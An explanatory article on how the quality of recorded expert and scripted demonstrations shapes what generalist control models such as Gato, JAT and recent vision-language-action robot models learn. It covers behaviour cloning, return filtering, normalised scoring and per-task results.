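# Training generalist control models on recorded expert and scripted behaviour: how the quality of the data shapes what they learn

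## What are these datasets, and how does a model learn control from them?

A generalist control model is a single neural network that plays many games or performs many robot tasks with one set of weights. Researchers usually train it on recordings of other controllers, which can be agents that each learned one task, hand-written programs, or people operating a robot remotely. The recordings form an offline dataset, a fixed collection that the model doesn't add to during training. The model therefore learns from situations that others reached and actions they chose, and the quality of those choices determines much of what it can do later.

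### A robot arm presses a button

In one task from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. At every timestep, a fraction of a second, the arm's controller receives an observation (where the gripper and the button are) and returns an action (which way to move and how tightly to close the gripper). The rule or network that chooses the action from the observation is called a policy. One attempt at the task, recorded from start to finish, is called an episode.

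The simulator also gives a reward at every timestep, which rises as the arm gets closer to finishing the job. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. The success rate is a cruder measure, the share of episodes in which the arm presses the button. An episode can fail and still earn a fair amount of reward, for example if the arm hovers next to the button without pressing it.

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, trained a separate agent on each Meta-World task and then recorded 10,000 episodes of each agent performing its task. Each agent is a specialist, because it is good at only one task, and a teacher, because its recorded behaviour goes into the dataset. The student is the network that learns from all the recordings together, here called JAT.

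A teacher can be a scripted policy instead of a trained network. A scripted policy solves the task by fixed rules, such as lining the gripper up with a button and then pushing until the button goes in. The script often reads the button's exact coordinates from the simulator, while the student may have only a camera image. Facts that the teacher has and the student cannot observe are called privileged information. JAT's dataset includes an example from BabyAI, a family of grid-world tasks with written instructions, where the teacher is a program with access to the whole grid and the student sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares.

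State coverage is how fully the data represents the situations the student will meet. If every recorded arm starts to the right of the button, the student has no example of an approach from the left. Action consistency is how often the data shows the same action in similar situations. It drops when one teacher approaches the button from above and another from the side. Success filtering means discarding episodes that failed, or whose return fell below some threshold, before training.

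### Copying actions, with and without reward

The simplest way to learn from the recordings is behaviour cloning: treat each recorded observation as a question and the teacher's action as the right answer. The student, with weights θ, assigns a probability to every possible action, and training minimises the negative log-probability of the actions that the teacher took:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

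Here o_t is the observation at timestep t, a_t is the teacher's recorded action, and π_θ is the student's policy. A timestep adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, many systems, including JAT, minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. This is equivalent to minimising the same loss if the policy is assumed to be a bell curve of fixed width centred on the predicted action.

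The training loss counts a failed attempt to press the button as much as a successful one, which is why the teacher's failures affect the student model so much.

Reinforcement learning works from the reward. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a set of benchmark datasets, state the standard goal: find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

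where r_t is the reward at timestep t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To reach that goal the agent ordinarily has to try things out, see what they earn, and try again. On a real robot this is slow and sometimes breaks the equipment.

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded steps and their rewards, without trying actions itself. In principle, it can do better than any single recording. Fu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with some journeys from A to B and others from B to C, which an algorithm can combine into a route from A to C that nobody travelled. But it has to estimate the value of actions that no one recorded, and Fu and colleagues warn that narrow datasets, which people and hand-written controllers tend to produce, can make these estimates diverge. Behaviour cloning avoids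 this problem because it doesn't estimate the value of actions.

### Scoring the student against its teacher

Returns differ wildly in scale from task to task, so an average over raw returns would mean little. The usual remedy is the expert-normalised score, which sets random play at 0 and the teacher's average at 1:

$$\text{expert-normalised score} = \frac{\text{student's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{teacher's return} - \text{random return}}$$

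On the button task, Gallouédec and colleagues measured an average return of 31.7 for random actions, 643.1 for the teacher and 560.0 for JAT. JAT's score is therefore (560.0 − 31.7) / (643.1 − 31.7), or 0.86. The score compares average returns, and many different mixtures of good and bad episodes would give the same result, so it does not mean that the arm pressed the button in 86 per cent of its attempts.

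A student can score above 1 if it beats its teacher, and below 0 if it does worse than chance. The score is undefined when the teacher only matches chance, as in the Atari game Venture, where JAT's teacher and the random player both average zero points. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because each group uses its own teachers and its own estimate of random play. Gallouédec and colleagues give this warning about their own comparison of JAT with Gato, the earlier model they based it on.

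### How Gato turns many tasks into one sequence

DeepMind's Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of weights. The tasks have different inputs and outputs. In an Atari game, the model receives images and chooses button presses; with a robot arm, it receives joint angles and sends motor commands; in a conversation, it reads and writes text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted all of this data into a single sequence of tokens, the small units in which a language model handles text. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next token. They limited it to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot in real time.

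The conversion depends on the kind of data. Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each of 32,000 word fragments. Button presses become whole numbers below 1,024. Continuous quantities such as joint angles take more work. The procedure first compresses each observed value x with a formula from audio coding,

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(|x|\mu + 1)}{\log(M\mu + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\; M = 256$$

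which gives small values most of the room: an input of 1 lands at about 0.45, an input of 10 at only 0.68, and an input of 256 at 1. The procedure then clips whatever lies outside the range from −1 to 1, cuts that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbers the bins from 32,000 upwards so that they do not collide with the text. Actions skip the compression, because they lie between −1 and 1 already. A motor command of 0.3, for instance, falls into bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.

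Images are processed differently. The procedure cuts each one into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them row by row. A small network then turns each patch into a vector without first converting it to whole numbers, and these vectors take up places in the sequence.

Each timestep consists of observation tokens, then a separator, then action tokens, and the timesteps appear in chronological order. The model's window holds 1,024 tokens, and the number of timesteps that fit depends on the task. In a game with images of 80 by 64 pixels and one button press per timestep, each timestep needs 22 tokens (20 for the image patches, one for the separator and one for the action), so the window covers 46 timesteps. Most episodes are longer than the window, so training draws random excerpts from them.

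The loss covers only part of the sequence. Reed and colleagues define a mask m that equals 1 where a token is text or a recorded action and 0 everywhere else, and they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)}, \dots, s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

where s_l is the token at position l of training sequence b. On control data this is behaviour cloning with a memory. The student predicts the teacher's action from everything earlier in the excerpt, and it predicts an action with several components one component at a time. Pictures and joint angles inform the prediction, but the model never has to predict them. Whether that is the best choice was an open question in 2022. When Gallouédec and colleagues later tried both on six tasks, a student that predicted actions alone scored 94.5 per cent, and one that also predicted observations, at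 a very small weight in the loss, scored 99.1 per cent. A heavy weight did some harm.

An arm has the same joints and the same kinds of observation whether it is pressing a button or opening a drawer, so the sequence may not show which task it is doing. Gato uses prompts to identify the task. In training, 25 per cent of the sequences in each batch begin with an excerpt from an episode by the same teacher on the same task. Half of these excerpts come from the end of the episode, where the finished result shows the goal, and the other half come from anywhere in the episode.

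At test time, the prompt is a successful demonstration, cut by default to its first 1,024 tokens. The environment then supplies an observation, the model produces the action tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns them into a motor command or a button press. This repeats with each new observation. The prompt alone can fill the context window. Reed and colleagues found it useful to add a memory mechanism at test time that carries earlier information forward, although they had trained the model without one.

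This kind of prompt selects among tasks the model has already learned. It did not teach Gato new tasks, because an informative demonstration took more tokens than the context window could hold, so Reed and colleagues adjusted the weights instead. Gato's documentation lists the expert's performance, in the prompts as well as in the training data, among the factors that may alter results. JAT uses no prompt, but it receives the latest reward as part of each observation and can often infer the task from that. It is still trained by plain imitation.

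### From distilled game players to robot models

The idea is older than Gato. In 2015 the standard game-playing agent was the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future return of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each DQN learned a single game. One trained on several games at once usually scored lower than the single-game networks, probably because the games' policies and reward scales interfered with one another. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained ten single-game DQNs separately and had one student network imitate them all. The student reached a geometric average of 89.3 per cent of the teachers' scores, ranging from 31.8 per cent in Space Invaders to 154.7 per cent in Seaquest. It had a separate output layer for each game and needed a label to tell it which one to use. Gato's shared tokens and prompts later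 made both unnecessary.

Rusu and colleagues also compared training signals on four games, using students that each learned a single game. Students that imitated only the teacher's top-rated action, as in behaviour cloning, did worse in all four games than students that matched the teacher's relative preferences over all actions. The researchers attribute this to noise in an imperfect teacher's top choice, which strict copying can amplify. This matters for later work because a dataset that records only the action taken permanently loses those preferences.

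*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015), published in the same month, let the student play during training and used the expert networks to supply the actions they would have taken in the situations it reached. According to the paper's analysis, this makes the student's shortfall grow only in proportion to the number of steps. When only the teacher plays, the shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a small error leads to a situation missing from the data, where another error is more likely. A fixed dataset gives up this advantage, but nobody has to keep the teachers running.

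The case for a single model has changed little since then. Parisotto and colleagues pointed out that Pong and Breakout both involve hitting a moving ball with a paddle, so one network can share what it learns between them and learn a related game faster. Reed and colleagues added that a common format provides more training data and saves engineers from creating a custom design for each domain. They also expected general models to improve with scale, as language models had.

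Today's successors are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a text instruction into robot actions. *RoboColosseum* (2026) counts OpenVLA, π0.5, GR00T and MolmoAct2 among them. Gato learned from scratch, whereas these models typically start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup is not enough to know how to grip it, and that the model still needs recordings of robots to learn the grip.

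A recent example is π0.7, a model of about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. It is trained to maximise the approximate log-likelihood of the recorded actions, given the recent observations and a prompt (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). This is the behaviour-cloning loss again, with two changes. The model predicts a short run of future actions at once, and the prompt can include an instruction, a picture of the desired result and labels for the speed and quality of the recorded episode. The labels are included because the dataset mixes careful human demonstrations with failures and the output of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

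Researchers have also returned to using trained specialists as live teachers. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train small specialists for the delicate moments of a robot task, such as fitting a peg into a hole, and use them to teach one vision-language-action model, which runs without them once trained. In the later part of training, the model acts alone and the specialists propose actions for the situations it reaches, much as the game experts did in 2015.

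## How are demonstrations collected from single-task experts?

Demonstrations can be recorded while a single-task expert is still training or after it has finished. A reinforcement learning agent starts out acting almost at random and improves over millions of steps, so recordings made throughout training include its early mistakes as well as its best play. Recordings made after training show only the finished agent. Gato's data came mostly from agents that were still training, and JAT's from agents that had finished.

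### Gato's teachers, recorded as they learned

For most of Gato's simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning and saved part of its experience during training. For each Atari game, they trained an agent with the Muesli algorithm for 200 million steps and saved a random sample of about 20,000 episodes from that training.

For Meta-World, the researchers trained an agent with an algorithm called MPO and gave it the internal state of the physics simulator, which the recordings also contain. For the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to move and balance, they trained two agents per task. One was trained with an algorithm called D4PG and received exact measurements of the body, while the other was trained with MPO and received only images. For BabyAI, the researchers recorded 100,000 episodes on each level from the scripted bot that comes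 with the benchmark. The bot doesn't learn, so its episodes don't improve over time.

A few of the agents recorded for Gato were not specialists, or were not learning when the researchers recorded them. For DeepMind Lab, a family of 3D mazes and puzzles, the researchers trained one agent on 18 levels together, then recorded it on those levels and 237 others. For stacking blocks with a robot arm, they ran an agent from earlier work and kept only the attempts that ended in a finished stack, about 387,000 in simulation and 15,000 on the real arm. For walking and hopping bodies with various limbs removed, they trained 30 agents per body, each from a different random start. These agents may well have found different ways to walk, which would lower the action consistency of that data.

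Recording an agent throughout its training captures both good and bad play. If its return climbs steadily from 0 to 400 over 20,000 recorded episodes, half of them show play worth less than 200. A student that imitates every episode learns as much from the agent's weak early play as from its expert later play. The weak episodes are useful only for widening the state coverage, because a beginner gets into situations that an expert avoids. But the actions recorded in those situations are often the same ones that got the agent into trouble.

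### The 80 per cent filter

Reed and colleagues found it effective to train only on episodes whose return reached at least 80 per cent of what they call the expert return. This is the best average that the teacher sustained over a long run of consecutive episodes. If N is the number of recorded episodes and R_i is the return of episode i, the expert return is

$$R^{*} = \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1} R_i, \qquad W = \min(1000,\; 0.1\,N)$$

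and an episode stays in the dataset if R_i is at least 0.8 R*.

Take a teacher with 20,000 recorded episodes. A tenth of that is 2,000, so W is 1,000. The procedure averages episodes 1 to 1,000, then 2 to 1,001, and so on to the end, and takes the highest of these averages. If the highest is 400, the bar is 0.8 × 400 = 320, and every episode with a return below 320 goes. (The wording around the formula in the paper also describes 1,000 episodes as a minimum, which would make W 2,000 here. The formula itself gives 1,000.)

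Averaging over a long window keeps one lucky episode from raising the bar much. If a teacher that usually earns 400 has a single episode worth 10,000, the best average rises only to about 410 and the bar to 328. If the bar were 80 per cent of the best single episode, it would be 8,000, and only the lucky episode would pass. Taking the maximum over all windows also handles a teacher that gets worse late in training, because the bar is still based on its best stretch.

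For the agent whose score rises steadily from 0 to 400, the best window is the last 1,000 episodes, which average 390. The threshold is 312, and about 4,400 of the 20,000 episodes pass, all from roughly the last fifth of training. The filter therefore removes most of the learning process and leaves data close to what a finished agent would produce.

The filter keeps an episode only if its return is at least 80 per cent of the teacher's own best average. Suppose two teachers learn the same game, and one peaks at an average of 400 and the other at 4,000. The filter keeps an episode worth 350 from the weaker teacher and discards one worth 3,000 from the stronger. This makes each teacher's data more uniform but doesn't compensate for a poor teacher. If a teacher never scores, its best average and the threshold are both 0, and every episode passes. If its best average is −100, the threshold is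 −80, which is higher than any return the teacher sustained, so the rule would discard most of its best play. The published rule has no exception for either case.

The paper's table of datasets lists 63,400 episodes for the 51 standard Atari games, about 6 per cent of the roughly one million expected at about 20,000 recorded episodes per game. For a further 28 Atari tasks, with varied game modes and difficulty, it lists 28,400 episodes, about 5 per cent of a likely 560,000. The filter probably removed the rest, but this is an inference, because the table gives only totals. The two sets average about 1,240 and 1,010 episodes per game, so a simple cap of around a thousand could also explain them. The BabyAI figures are consistent with filtering. The table lists 4.61 million episodes for 46 levels, or about 100,000 per level, with no visible loss, which would be expected if the bot nearly always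 plays well, but also if nobody filtered its data.

Gato trained on the surviving Atari episodes many times. They make up about 0.1 per cent of all its control episodes, yet Reed and colleagues drew 9.5 per cent of the training sequences from them. The batch size and number of training steps imply that Gato went through its standard Atari data about 40 times and its BabyAI data about twice, but covered only a quarter of its DeepMind Lab data. A bad episode that slips past the filter therefore does more harm in a small dataset than in a large one.

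When the researchers later adapted Gato to new tasks, they applied a stricter rule, keeping only the 2,000 episodes with the highest returns. They then drew smaller sets from these, ranging from 1,000 episodes to one. Ranking avoids the problem with zero and negative scores, but it too keeps 2,000 episodes however bad the teacher is.

### JAT's teachers, recorded after training

Gallouédec and colleagues trained their Atari teachers for 2 billion steps per game, ten times as long as Gato's. They used PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. They then collected about 500,000 steps of play for each game, so games with shorter episodes contributed more of them.

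The Meta-World teachers learned with PPO too, as did one agent for each of 11 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which bodies run, swim or reach for a target. The MuJoCo agents also produced 10,000 episodes each. The BabyAI demonstrations came from the same bot used for Gato, with 100,000 episodes recorded on each of 39 levels.

| | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| When the teachers were recorded | Mostly during training | After training |
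| Atari teacher | Muesli, 200 million steps per game | PPO, 2 billion steps per game |
| Atari recordings | About 20,000 episodes per game | About 500,000 steps per game |
| Meta-World | MPO, 94,600 episodes in the final data for 45 tasks | PPO, 10,000 episodes for each of 50 tasks |
| Simulated bodies | D4PG from measurements, MPO from images | PPO, 10,000 episodes per task |
| BabyAI | Built-in bot, 100,000 episodes per level | Built-in bot, 100,000 episodes per level |
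| Filter on returns | At least 80 per cent of the expert return | None described |

When episodes are recorded from a fully trained agent, the share of bad play depends on how reliable the agent is at the end of training, not on how fast it learned. If the agent fails one time in ten, about 1,000 of its 10,000 episodes are failures. Recording more episodes doesn't change that share, and without a filter all the failures go into the training data. The episodes also tend to cover a narrower range of states, because a skilled agent seldom enters situations it has learned to avoid.

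Once Gato's filter has removed the early episodes, the main remaining difference between the two recipes is that the filter also removes a trained teacher's low-scoring episodes, while JAT keeps them. This hardly matters for a consistent teacher. The returns of JAT's button-pressing agent had a spread of only about 2 per cent of their average, so an 80 per cent threshold would remove almost nothing. The difference is large for an erratic teacher, and JAT's teachers ranged from far above human level to the Venture agent that never scored. Gallouédec and colleagues list better expert data as a clear opportunity for improvement.

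They also stopped every Meta-World episode after 100 steps, which they found was enough to solve the tasks. Without this limit, much of the dataset would show arms that had finished their task, such as pressing a button, and were holding their position until time ran out. If an arm finished at step 80 of a 500-step episode, for example, 420 of the 500 recorded actions, or 84 per cent, would show it staying put. Stopping at step 100 reduces that share to 20 per cent. A student trained on the uncut data could achieve a low loss by learning mainly to hold still.

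The cut also has drawbacks. An attempt that would have succeeded at step 130 enters the data as unfinished, and the student has no example of what to do after step 100. Returns also shrink, so a return over 100 steps isn't comparable to one over 500.

It is also unclear whether all the published data has the cut. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, includes an example in the JAT code's instructions that loads the first episode of the Assembly task, and that episode has 500 rewards. The example may be out of date, or the file may differ from the paper's description. Anyone who trains on the data should check episode lengths first.

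### How robot data is gathered today

Gato's method for collecting Atari data would be impractical on a physical robot. The arm in Gato's block-stacking task acts 20 times a second, so 200 million steps would take almost four months of continuous operation for a single task. Most robot data therefore starts with people, and researchers add data from simulators and from robots that work on their own.

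In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Often the operator moves a "leader" arm and the robot copies the motion. Gao and colleagues describe one such device, GELLO, which has the same joint structure as the robot it controls, making the motion straightforward to copy. Good demonstrations are slow to produce. In one study that the survey covers, additional demonstrations in one setting had diminishing returns, while generalisation improved roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects.

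Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot, so it is easy to collect them in many places. In the UMI design, a person picks things up with a gripper that has a camera at the wrist, and software later converts the recorded motion into robot commands. But the person may make a movement that the robot's arm cannot follow, so the timing and reach need checking afterwards.

Robots can also collect data by themselves if each attempt can be judged and the scene reset automatically. QT-Opt, an early example in the survey, used seven arms to attempt more than 580,000 grasps of objects in a bin over about 800 robot-hours. A program compared pictures of the bin before and after each grasp to check whether an object was gone, and the arm reset the scene by dropping the object back. A scripted policy made the first attempts, and learned policies took over once they succeeded half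 the time.

The success rate in such data depends heavily on the controller. AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks to robots in unfamiliar rooms, can assign each task to a human operator, a scripted policy or RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. According to Gao and colleagues, the human operators succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes, the scripts in 21 per cent and RT-2 in fewer than 5 per cent, and the dataset includes both successes and failures. A student trained on all the episodes without labels to distinguish them would imitate very different teachers at once. The same problem arises when a person takes over from a struggling robot partway through an episode. The record has to show who was in control at each moment, or the robot's mistake and the person's correction will appear to come from one teacher.

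Simulators supply the largest numbers of episodes. MimicGen generates new demonstrations from human ones. It splits a human recording into parts that each involve one object, shifts each part to fit a new position of that object, runs the result in the simulator, and keeps only the successful runs. It produced more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks from about 200 human ones. This is another case of success filtering, which, according to the survey, tilts the data towards situations that were already easy to solve.

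Some robotics work also still uses specialist agents. *RDGen* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, transfers them to a real robot and records them as they carry out tasks. The recordings then serve as demonstrations for a vision-language-action model.

### What goes into a generalist robot model in 2026

The amount of data collected has grown quickly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the growth from about 130,000 episodes for RT-1, a 2022 robot model, to about 10,000 hours for π0 and about 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories.

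Recent mixtures combine the sources in different proportions. The robot data in *PRIME W0* (2026) comes to about 10,000 hours, of which 60 per cent is from teleoperation, 30 per cent from handheld grippers and 10 per cent from simulation. *PDRVLA* (2026) lists 14,893 hours from real robots, 10,259 from handheld grippers and 8,868 from simulation. Simulation makes up about 26 per cent of those hours but 43 per cent of the trajectories, because a simulated trajectory lasts about 17 seconds on average and a real one about 43 seconds.

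*Qwen-VLA* (2026) breaks down its pretraining mixture in unusual detail. Robot manipulation makes up 74.2 per cent, navigation 7.5 per cent and first-person video of people 6.0 per cent. The team's own synthetic simulation makes up only 3.7 per cent, despite containing 8 million or more trajectories. Images, text and driving questions account for nearly all of the rest. The manipulation data includes more than 10,000 hours from public robot datasets, some simulated trajectories from motion planners, which are a kind of scripted policy, and more than 1,000 hours that the team recorded itself. Those recordings make up about 20 per cent of the whole mixture, so an hour of them counts several times as much as an hour of public data.

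*Qwen-VLA* uses different cleaning rules from Gato's. For the robot data, the team removed episodes with missing or corrupted images, unusual length, hardly any movement, or an instruction that doesn't match the motion. These rules catch broken records, but a clean recording of a robot that fumbles and drops the cup could pass all of them. Some datasets lack recorded actions, so the team estimated them from the change in the robot's position between one moment and the next. From those datasets, the student learns the motion that took place, which may differ from the teacher's command.

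π0.7 comes closest to Gato's original idea. Its training data includes human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, corrections by people who stepped in, public datasets, videos of people and material from the web. Ai and colleagues also added recordings of earlier models during tests, including episodes that π*0.6, the company's previous model, produced while reinforcement learning was turning it into specialists for jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. As with Gato, a generalist learns from agents that were still improving. The treatment of weak episodes is the opposite, though. Where Gato's filter discards them, π0.7's dataset keeps them and relies on its labels to tell them apart. People score the quality of an episode from 1 to 5 and mark each stretch that contains a mistake, so this approach needs human work that Gato's automatic rule did not.

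### What dataset documentation discloses about the teachers

Users of a dataset need to know how good the experts that produced it were, but documentation varies a great deal. Minari, a public library of offline datasets, has a page for each dataset. The page for the Farama Foundation's *Expert* dataset for Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to touch a target, is among the fuller ones. It lists the learning algorithm (SAC), the length of training (10 million steps) and the size of the dataset (10,000 episodes of 50 steps), and it links to the code. Its only statement about quality is that the policy is "able to always reach the goal quickly", and it gives no measured success rate or spread of returns.

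Other entries give less detail. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Ant* page lists three datasets for a four-legged simulated body: expert, medium and simple. It links to the training of the expert policy, but for the other two datasets it gives only the Ant environment as the source. The names suggest weaker teachers, but the page doesn't show how much weaker they are, or whether the data came from one mediocre agent or a mixture of good and bad ones. A mixture would give a student different behaviour to learn from than a single mediocre agent would, even if the average returns were equal.

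JAT's paper documents the data much better than its code repository does. The instructions from Hugging Face list the groups of tasks and explain how to load an episode, but don't describe the teachers' skill. In the paper, Gallouédec and colleagues give the average and spread of the teacher's returns for every control task, plot the full distributions, and name the two Meta-World tasks, Assembly and Disassemble, on which the agents fell short of the expected performance. They also released the trained teachers and the recordings, including the rewards. Users can therefore add up the rewards to get each episode's return, apply a filter like Gato's, or rerun a teacher to measure its success rate.

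Papers on robot models often don't even report how much data they used. Kadam and Parsa found that only 16 of 43 works on manipulation give a single count of robot episodes, and that some give only phrases such as "thousands of hours". They propose a minimum that every paper should report, including the episodes and hours used in each stage of training and the share of data that doesn't come from robots. Their minimum doesn't include the success rate of the recorded episodes.

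## What did Gato and JAT learn from experts of uneven skill?

Gato scored more than half as well as its teachers on over 450 of its 604 tasks, with random play counted as zero. Reed and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each control task and averaged the results. JAT, which has about a sixth of Gato's parameters, did about as well on Atari but worse on Meta-World. These results date from 2022 and 2024, so they don't show what current models can do, but they are still useful for studying the teachers because Gallouédec and colleagues reported the average and spread of each teacher's returns alongside JAT's.

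### Results by domain

The table gives average expert-normalised scores in per cent.

| Domain | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2 | 86.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 91.4 | – |
| Meta-World | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated arm) | 83.8 | – |
| MuJoCo bodies | – | 73.6 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 68.0 | – |
| Control Suite, from measurements | 63.6 | – |
| Modular RL (bodies with limbs removed) | 62.9 | – |
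| Procgen (video games with generated levels) | 60.8 | – |
| Block stacking, simulated | 58.0 | – |
| Atari, varied modes | 57.8 | – |
| Atari, standard games | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Control Suite, from images | 26.3 | – |

JAT's published averages don't quite match its scores on individual tasks. Those scores average about 25 per cent on Atari and about 60 per cent on Meta-World, so the published averages may come from a different evaluation run.

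A domain's average score can also hide differences between its tasks. On the Control Suite with measurements as input, Gato scored above 80 per cent on 18 of 30 tasks but did not pass 50 per cent on nine. On Meta-World, it passed 50 per cent on 44 of 45 tasks but passed 90 per cent on only three.

Each score is relative to that task's own teacher, so a weak teacher sets a lower standard for its student and is a poor explanation for a low score. The gap between the two Control Suite rows doesn't isolate the effect of teacher quality either, because the teachers used different algorithms and the student received different inputs.

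Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, its teachers also scored below the human average. The Atari-only model therefore beat the average human in every game where its teacher did, while Gato fell short in about 20 of those games. Weak teachers can't explain that shortfall, which more likely arose because Gato had to divide its capacity and training time between Atari and hundreds of other tasks.

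### How the teachers' skill varied

A teacher's skill can vary between tasks, between episodes of one task, and over the course of its training.

JAT's Atari teachers varied widely in skill from game to game. They beat the average human in 43 of 57 games and more than doubled the human score in 31, but in seven they scored less than a tenth of it. In Pitfall, one of those seven, the teacher averaged −1.4 points, the student −6.7 and random play −229.4, which gives the student a high expert-normalised score of 0.98. But the student had copied a teacher that avoided losing points and hardly ever won any, so the raw scores are more informative here than the normalised ones.

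Episodes of one task can vary just as much. In Chopper Command, the teacher averaged 90,991 points and the student averaged 2,417. The teacher's standard deviation was 270,877, so a small number of huge scores must have pulled up its average.

Changes in an expert's skill over its training matter only for Gato, whose filter removed most of the early, weak episodes. Reed and colleagues give no scores for a model trained without the filter, so neither paper measures what a model learns from an expert's early mistakes.

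### Push Back, Asterix and Basketball

These are JAT's raw scores on eight tasks. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across episodes. The first four tasks come from Meta-World, the next three from Atari and the last from BabyAI.

| Task | Random play | Teacher | Student | Expert-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Back | 1.2 | 85.0 ± 107.1 | 82.2 ± 108.0 | 0.97 |
| Push | 5.5 | 750.6 ± 44.0 | 702.4 ± 157.6 | 0.94 |
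| Stick Push | 2.8 | 627.9 ± 10.2 | 303.2 ± 298.8 | 0.48 |
| Basketball | 2.8 | 628.0 ± 2.0 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 3,699.6 ± 2,421.3 | 800.0 ± 584.9 | 0.17 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 703.0 ± 203.6 | 8.8 ± 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Krull | 1,598.0 | 11,439.8 ± 1,218.3 | 10,720.5 ± 1,284.1 | 0.93 |
| Pickup Dist | 0.10 | 0.86 ± 0.21 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 1.05 |

On Push Back, where the arm pushes an object back to a target, the teacher was erratic and the student became erratic in nearly the same way. The standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests many episodes worth almost nothing and some that went well. Suppose, as a simplification, that every episode either succeeds with one fixed return or earns only the random return r. If m is the average return and s the standard deviation, the share of successful episodes is

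$$p = \frac{(m-r)^2}{(m-r)^2 + s^2}$$

This gives success rates of about 38 per cent for the teacher and 36 per cent for the student, with a successful episode worth roughly 220 to 230 in both cases. These are estimates, because the paper doesn't report success rates for this task. But the student's score of 0.97 clearly doesn't mean it had mastered Push Back. On Push, where it learned from a reliable teacher, it scored slightly lower, at 0.94, yet its average return was more than eight times as high.

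On Stick Push, however, the student was unreliable even though the teacher's returns hardly varied. The student's success rate, estimated with the same formula, was about 50 per cent, so something other than the teacher's failures caused the unreliability.

In Asterix, the teacher was poor, averaging 3,699.6 points, while R2D2, a reinforcement learning agent published in 2019, had reached 999,153. Gallouédec and colleagues use this example to argue that better teachers would produce a better generalist. They may be right, but the student gained only 17 per cent of its teacher's advantage over random play. If it gained the same share from a teacher as good as R2D2, it would score about 169,000.

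The other Atari games give little reason to expect that share to hold. A good teacher wasn't enough in Breakout, where the teacher averaged 703 points and its student 8.8. A high score requires returning the ball for a long time, so even a small rate of copying errors probably ends the student's game early. In Krull, though, a good teacher did produce a good student.

On Pickup Dist, a BabyAI level, the student did better than its imperfect teacher, a scripted bot. The bot averaged 0.86, and the student averaged 0.90 with a third of the spread, despite seeing only part of the grid.

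Basketball is the hardest case to explain, because the expert was strong and almost perfectly consistent, yet the model learned nothing from it. The model's returns were lower and less varied than those of random play, so the arm probably did much the same useless thing in every attempt.

### Could JAT tell which task it was doing?

Gallouédec and colleagues suggest that JAT may have failed at Basketball because it couldn't identify the task. Without a prompt, it has only the starting positions and the rewards to go by. If it confused Basketball with another task, it could have carried out the wrong movement very consistently, which would fit the narrow spread of its returns.

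Scores on some pairs of similar tasks support this idea. JAT scored 0.84 on Handle Press but 0.01 on Handle Press Side, 0.99 on Sweep Into but 0.01 on Sweep, and 0.94 on Push but 0.21 on Push Wall. The teachers were good at all six tasks. One would expect these gaps if JAT often performed the more familiar task in each pair. But JAT scored 0.99 on both Door Open and Door Close, so it doesn't always confuse similar tasks.

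The researchers tested the idea on ten randomly chosen Meta-World tasks. They compared a separate model for each task, one shared model that received rewards, and one shared model that didn't. Even without rewards, the shared model scored 97.6 per cent, averaged over the middle half of the results. The model with rewards had an estimated 51.8 per cent chance of beating the one without, give or take 2.5 points, so there may be no difference between them. The plain average showed a larger gap, which the researchers attributed to a few tasks that the model often failed to identify.

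Task confusion was therefore rare in this test, but severe where it occurred. Ten tasks also offer fewer chances for confusion than the 50 that the full JAT had to tell apart, so the test can't establish what happened in Basketball. Confusion also can't explain every failure. JAT averaged 0.02 on the BabyAI level Move Two Across S8N9, even though the instruction states the goal and the bot averaged 0.96.

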